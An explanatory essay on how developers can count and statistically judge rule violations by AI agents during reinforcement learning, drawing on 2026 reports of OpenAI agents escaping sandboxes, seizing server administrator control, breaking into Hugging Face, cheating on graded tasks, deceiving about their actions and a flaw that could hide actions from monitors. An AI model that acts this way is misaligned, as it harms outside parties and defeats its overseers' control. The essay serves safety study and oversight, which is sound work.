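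Violations often cluster by task, which makes high counts more common. Suppose the batch has 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and violations in attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.05. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 and raises the standard deviation to 6.5. A total of 20 is then unremarkable, but if 15 of the 20 violations come from one task, developers should look at that task.

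A threshold for single batches also misses small increases. If the violation rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the average batch contains about 12 violations instead of 10, too small a difference to notice. Over 100 batches, the expected total rises from 1,024 to 1,229. If episodes are independent, that increase is more than six standard deviations, so developers should watch running totals too.

A record without any violations still leaves room for doubt. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

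$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million episodes would contain about 10,000 violations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million episodes without a violation.

### When one violation is enough

If one violation can do serious harm, the developers should act on the first. The telephone company should act the first time a stranger gets into a customer's account, but it can wait for a second batch before it investigates late answers.

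A single violation can also be strong evidence against an estimate of how rare violations are. Suppose developers expected an agent to escape its test environment once in ten million episodes, and it escapes within the first 10,000. If their estimate was right, the chance of an escape that early was about 1 in 1,000, so the estimate was probably wrong.

Violations can become more serious without becoming more frequent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Developers who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the change.

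Agents that share what they find also break the assumption that episodes are independent. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages through a shared software server, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. Staff repaired it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route and used what they found there to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

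Outsiders also have a stake in how many violations a developer tolerates, since they may bear the harm. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Sean Heelan's argument that a company should train this way only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage is limited and the company pays for it, but considers unlimited damage very different.

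### Choosing the denominator

A violation rate depends on which episodes developers count. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in 1.5% of test runs, the model tried to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. Anthropic said that these were adversarial tests in which the model could complete the task only by escaping.

Suppose one ordinary task in 10,000 presents the same choice, and the model never tries to escape otherwise. The overall rate is then 1.5 attempts per million episodes. If a training set contains many broken tasks, the rate could be much closer to 1.5%.

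Asianet Newsable also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This count is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because 20,000 incidents would be one per 10 runs in 200,000 runs but one per 1,000 in 20 million. The total also combines real incidents with tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The violation rate per episode also depends on the episode's length. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of a violation at each step, the rate is 0.05% for episodes of 5 steps and 4.9% for episodes of 500. The rate can therefore rise when a developer gives an agent more time, even if the policy hasn't changed.

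### Violations that earn more reward

To find out whether the reward favours violations, developers can compare the results of violating and compliant attempts. They have to make the comparison within the same task. Suppose the telephone company records 1,000 answers:

| Questions | On-time answers | Share right | Late answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 90% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 100 | 20% | 80 | 50% |
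| All | 900 | 82% | 100 | 59% |

Late answers are right more often than on-time answers on both easy and hard questions. They are right less often overall only because most of them are answers to hard questions. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same question, so it will reinforce lateness here unless a penalty outweighs the gain.

The training program already calculates the average advantage of violating attempts after any penalties, which is a useful test statistic. If this average is positive, developers can raise the penalty according to the $g/p$ rule, penalize an earlier step that leads to the violation, or stop rewarding whatever the violation gains.

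OpenAI found this kind of failure when it reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It used a flaw in the test set-up to obtain the original and copied it into its answer. The training program gave the answer a positive reward, which reinforced the cheating. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

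The incident report says cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents in one of those runs also probed their surroundings more and more. OpenAI says the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. It is right to be cautious, because a more capable agent might find more shortcuts even if they earned no reward. Comparing the advantages of cheating and honest attempts at the same tasks would be a more direct test.

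This part of the account also comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which came after the training.

Developers also have to look beyond the environment in which a violation occurs. During the July evaluation, most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They had read a public version of the grading code, which also checked how an agent found its answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's own version didn't include the check, so the continued attacks earned them no extra reward. Reviewing only that evaluation's rewards would have revealed no reason for the agents to continue. The more likely explanation is that earlier training had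 rewarded similar behaviour.

### Faulty limits and detectors

If the reward doesn't favour violations, the limit may be impossible to meet. Developers can test this by training a policy only to comply with the limit. If that policy still answers 3% of the telephone company's calls late, a 1% limit is probably unattainable on that system, although training may have missed a compliant policy. A hand-written program that meets the limit would show that it is attainable.

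If an agent cannot meet a limit, developers can relax it, allow more time or give the agent another permitted action, such as sending a holding message. But if the limit protects people from serious harm, developers should change or abandon the task instead of relaxing the limit.

A faulty detector can make a compliant policy appear to exceed its violation limit. If staff check the 20 flagged episodes in a batch of 1,000 by hand and find only 2 real violations, the rate of confirmed violations is 0.2%, well within a 1% limit. They also need to check a sample of unflagged episodes, because the detector may have missed some violations. Staff can also test the detector by inserting known violations into the log. If it finds 40 out of 50, it catches about 80% of violations like those, though it may do worse on kinds nobody thought to insert.

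Outside reviewers can find gaps that a company's own tests miss. In a pilot review that began on 21 July, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

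Equipment faults usually show up when developers sort violations by machine. If a batch runs on 16 equally busy servers and 15 of its 20 late answers come from one of them, that server is a more likely cause than the policy. After repairing it, developers should consider how many updates used the bad data. If the program has penalized compliant behaviour for weeks, it may be better to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from before the fault.

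### Tasks that invite violations

Some tasks leave an agent no permitted way to succeed. In a training run in May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the files through the shared software server. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a similar case from April 2026, in which a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents had trouble sharing files, so one uploaded the files to the public internet.

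When a task can't be done within the limits, training strongly reinforces any violation that succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts such a task 64 times, failing 63 times within its limits and succeeding once by breaking one. If the training program divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the violating attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9, the highest possible in a group of 64. In a group where half the attempts succeed, a successful violation would get only +1.

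To find such tasks, developers can count violations by task. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Task difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the agents that reasoned longest were also the most likely to use the board.

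Developers can remove or repair broken tasks, but they won't find all of them in a large training set. OpenAI is therefore making wider use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards aren't enough by themselves. If 63 attempts earn 0.5 points for reporting the problem and one earns 1 point for breaking a limit, the violating attempt still gets a normalized advantage of +7.9. A violation has to earn less than an honest report, so the graders must also detect when the agent completed the task by breaking a limit.

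Rewarding reports can also teach an agent to call difficult tasks broken. If a report earns 0.5 points and the grader accepts a fifth of false reports, reporting a solvable task as broken earns 0.1 points on average. The agent then scores better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 10%. Developers can limit this by including difficult tasks they know are solvable.

Another test is to run the same policy in a changed environment. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT. The policy was the same in both tests, so anyone who runs it without those instructions may see the higher rate again.

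### Waiting for the policy to learn

If the violation rate is falling and violating attempts have a negative average advantage, the policy may just need more training. If each update multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9, a rate of 6% falls below 1% after 18 updates. With 1,024 episodes per update, the policy commits about 535 violations during those updates.

If the violation rate is too high for live calls, the company should move training into a simulation or filter the policy's actions until the rate is low enough. Developers should measure the rate on a fixed set of test tasks, because the rate during training can also fall when the training tasks become easier.

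If the policy used to comply and no longer does, returning to an older checkpoint may be better than training further. Developers have to test the checkpoint they choose again on new episodes, because the one with the best result may only have been lucky. For example, if 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 1% and each goes through 300 test episodes, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them shows no violations.

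OpenAI went back further when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to act without the user's permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which would preserve the earlier work.

Restoring an older checkpoint doesn't fix other models that have already learned from the faulty one. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, and of models derived from it. In later guidelines, OpenAI recommended that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and answers it graded, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

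### The pauses of 2026

Developers should stop a run if the next violation could do serious harm and they have no reliable way to block it. They should also stop the run if violations are increasing and they don't know why, because further training may reinforce the cause.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company had paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods. In one example, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the task instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the task instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers.

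During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in these replays, so the before-and-after comparison is inexact.

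OpenAI's broader pause in August stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while the company strengthened its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Smaller runs limit the harm from violations but reveal less about rare ones. After 30,000 episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which would mean about 1,000 violations in ten million episodes.

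The third pause followed the September incident in which a model in training reached the internet. CNA dates the incident to 2 September, but most accounts say 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause that ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training without internet access.

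According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's search found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route may still exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI has prepared for that possibility with a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

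The repairs in these reports mostly change the environment. Cutting off internet access makes escape much harder, whether or not escaping would still earn more reward. But it doesn't show whether the models would still try to escape, so OpenAI also needs to count blocked attempts and check the rewards those attempts receive.

Developers can also delay training for reasons other than violations. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models, which comes before reinforcement learning, by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

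### OpenAI's guidelines for further training

On 28 September 2026, during the third pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for deciding whether a run should continue. It proposes that developers prepare structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would form a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

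According to the technical advice described in The Indian Express, developers should use both AI agents and people to find faulty training tasks, and adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning. Developers should also keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set blocking thresholds, presumably levels at which work can't go ahead. This tracking matters because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test episodes without a violation but recognizes the test in 40% of them. If developers count only the other 1,800, the upper estimate of its violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.17%.

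Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. According to IT之家, OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to report problems early, but it could also tempt them to classify incidents as minor. Clear definitions of severity would make that harder.

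The August incident report had already defined three levels of response: contain the problem immediately, correct it during training, or correct it before the next run. For the telephone company, an exposed account would belong to the first level, an increase in skipped identity checks to the second, and a small excess of late answers in simulation to the third.

The new guidelines cover how to investigate incidents, including finding the root cause and publishing the results. thezvi considers them a large improvement on current practice but wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the agent abandons it. This addition is sensible because recording attempts gives developers far more information about the policy. If a filter stops 99 of 100 escape attempts, a log of only successful escapes omits those 99.

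### Whether fixing known cases is enough

Developers can only repair violations they know about. If they penalize each one as they find it, the policy may learn to avoid those particular actions but keep the tendency that produced them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms with reducing the underlying misalignment. thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely heavily on lists of known risks.

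The events of July support the objection. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew agents had used to take control of its software server, but agents found a different way onto the internet a day after evaluations resumed. The repairs closed some routes without changing the policy's tendency to look for others.

OpenAI warned in July that no fixed set of evaluations can cover every behaviour, and in August that future incidents may not resemble this one. But it also reports that its long-running model behaved more safely in use when it did better on evaluations based on real failures. OpenAI gives no figures for this, and it changed the monitoring at the same time, so the new evaluations may explain only part of the improvement.

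How much a repair generalizes depends on what it changes. Blocking one web address closes only one route, while rewarding an agent for stopping when a task is broken could affect its behaviour in thousands of tasks. Developers can test how well a repair generalizes by leaving some kinds of violation out of training. Suppose they know of ten kinds and train against seven. If violations of those seven kinds fall by 90% and the other three by 10%, the policy has mostly learned the specific cases. If both fall by 90%, the training has probably changed something more general.

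Developers can also estimate how many violations belong to kinds they have never seen. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next violation is of a new kind:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of violations}}$$

If a log contains 200 violations and 30 kinds occur only once, about 15% of future violations will be of a new kind. Perfectly fixing every known kind would then reduce violations by only about 85%, unless the fixes also work on new kinds.

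The estimate is probably too low for a log of agents' misbehaviour, because detectors are better at finding familiar kinds. For its review of past training, OpenAI improved its monitors specifically to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. The formula also assumes that the mix of violations stays the same, but training against the known kinds can push the policy toward others. Developers should therefore recalculate the share of new kinds after each repair and keep searching for violations their current detectors would miss.
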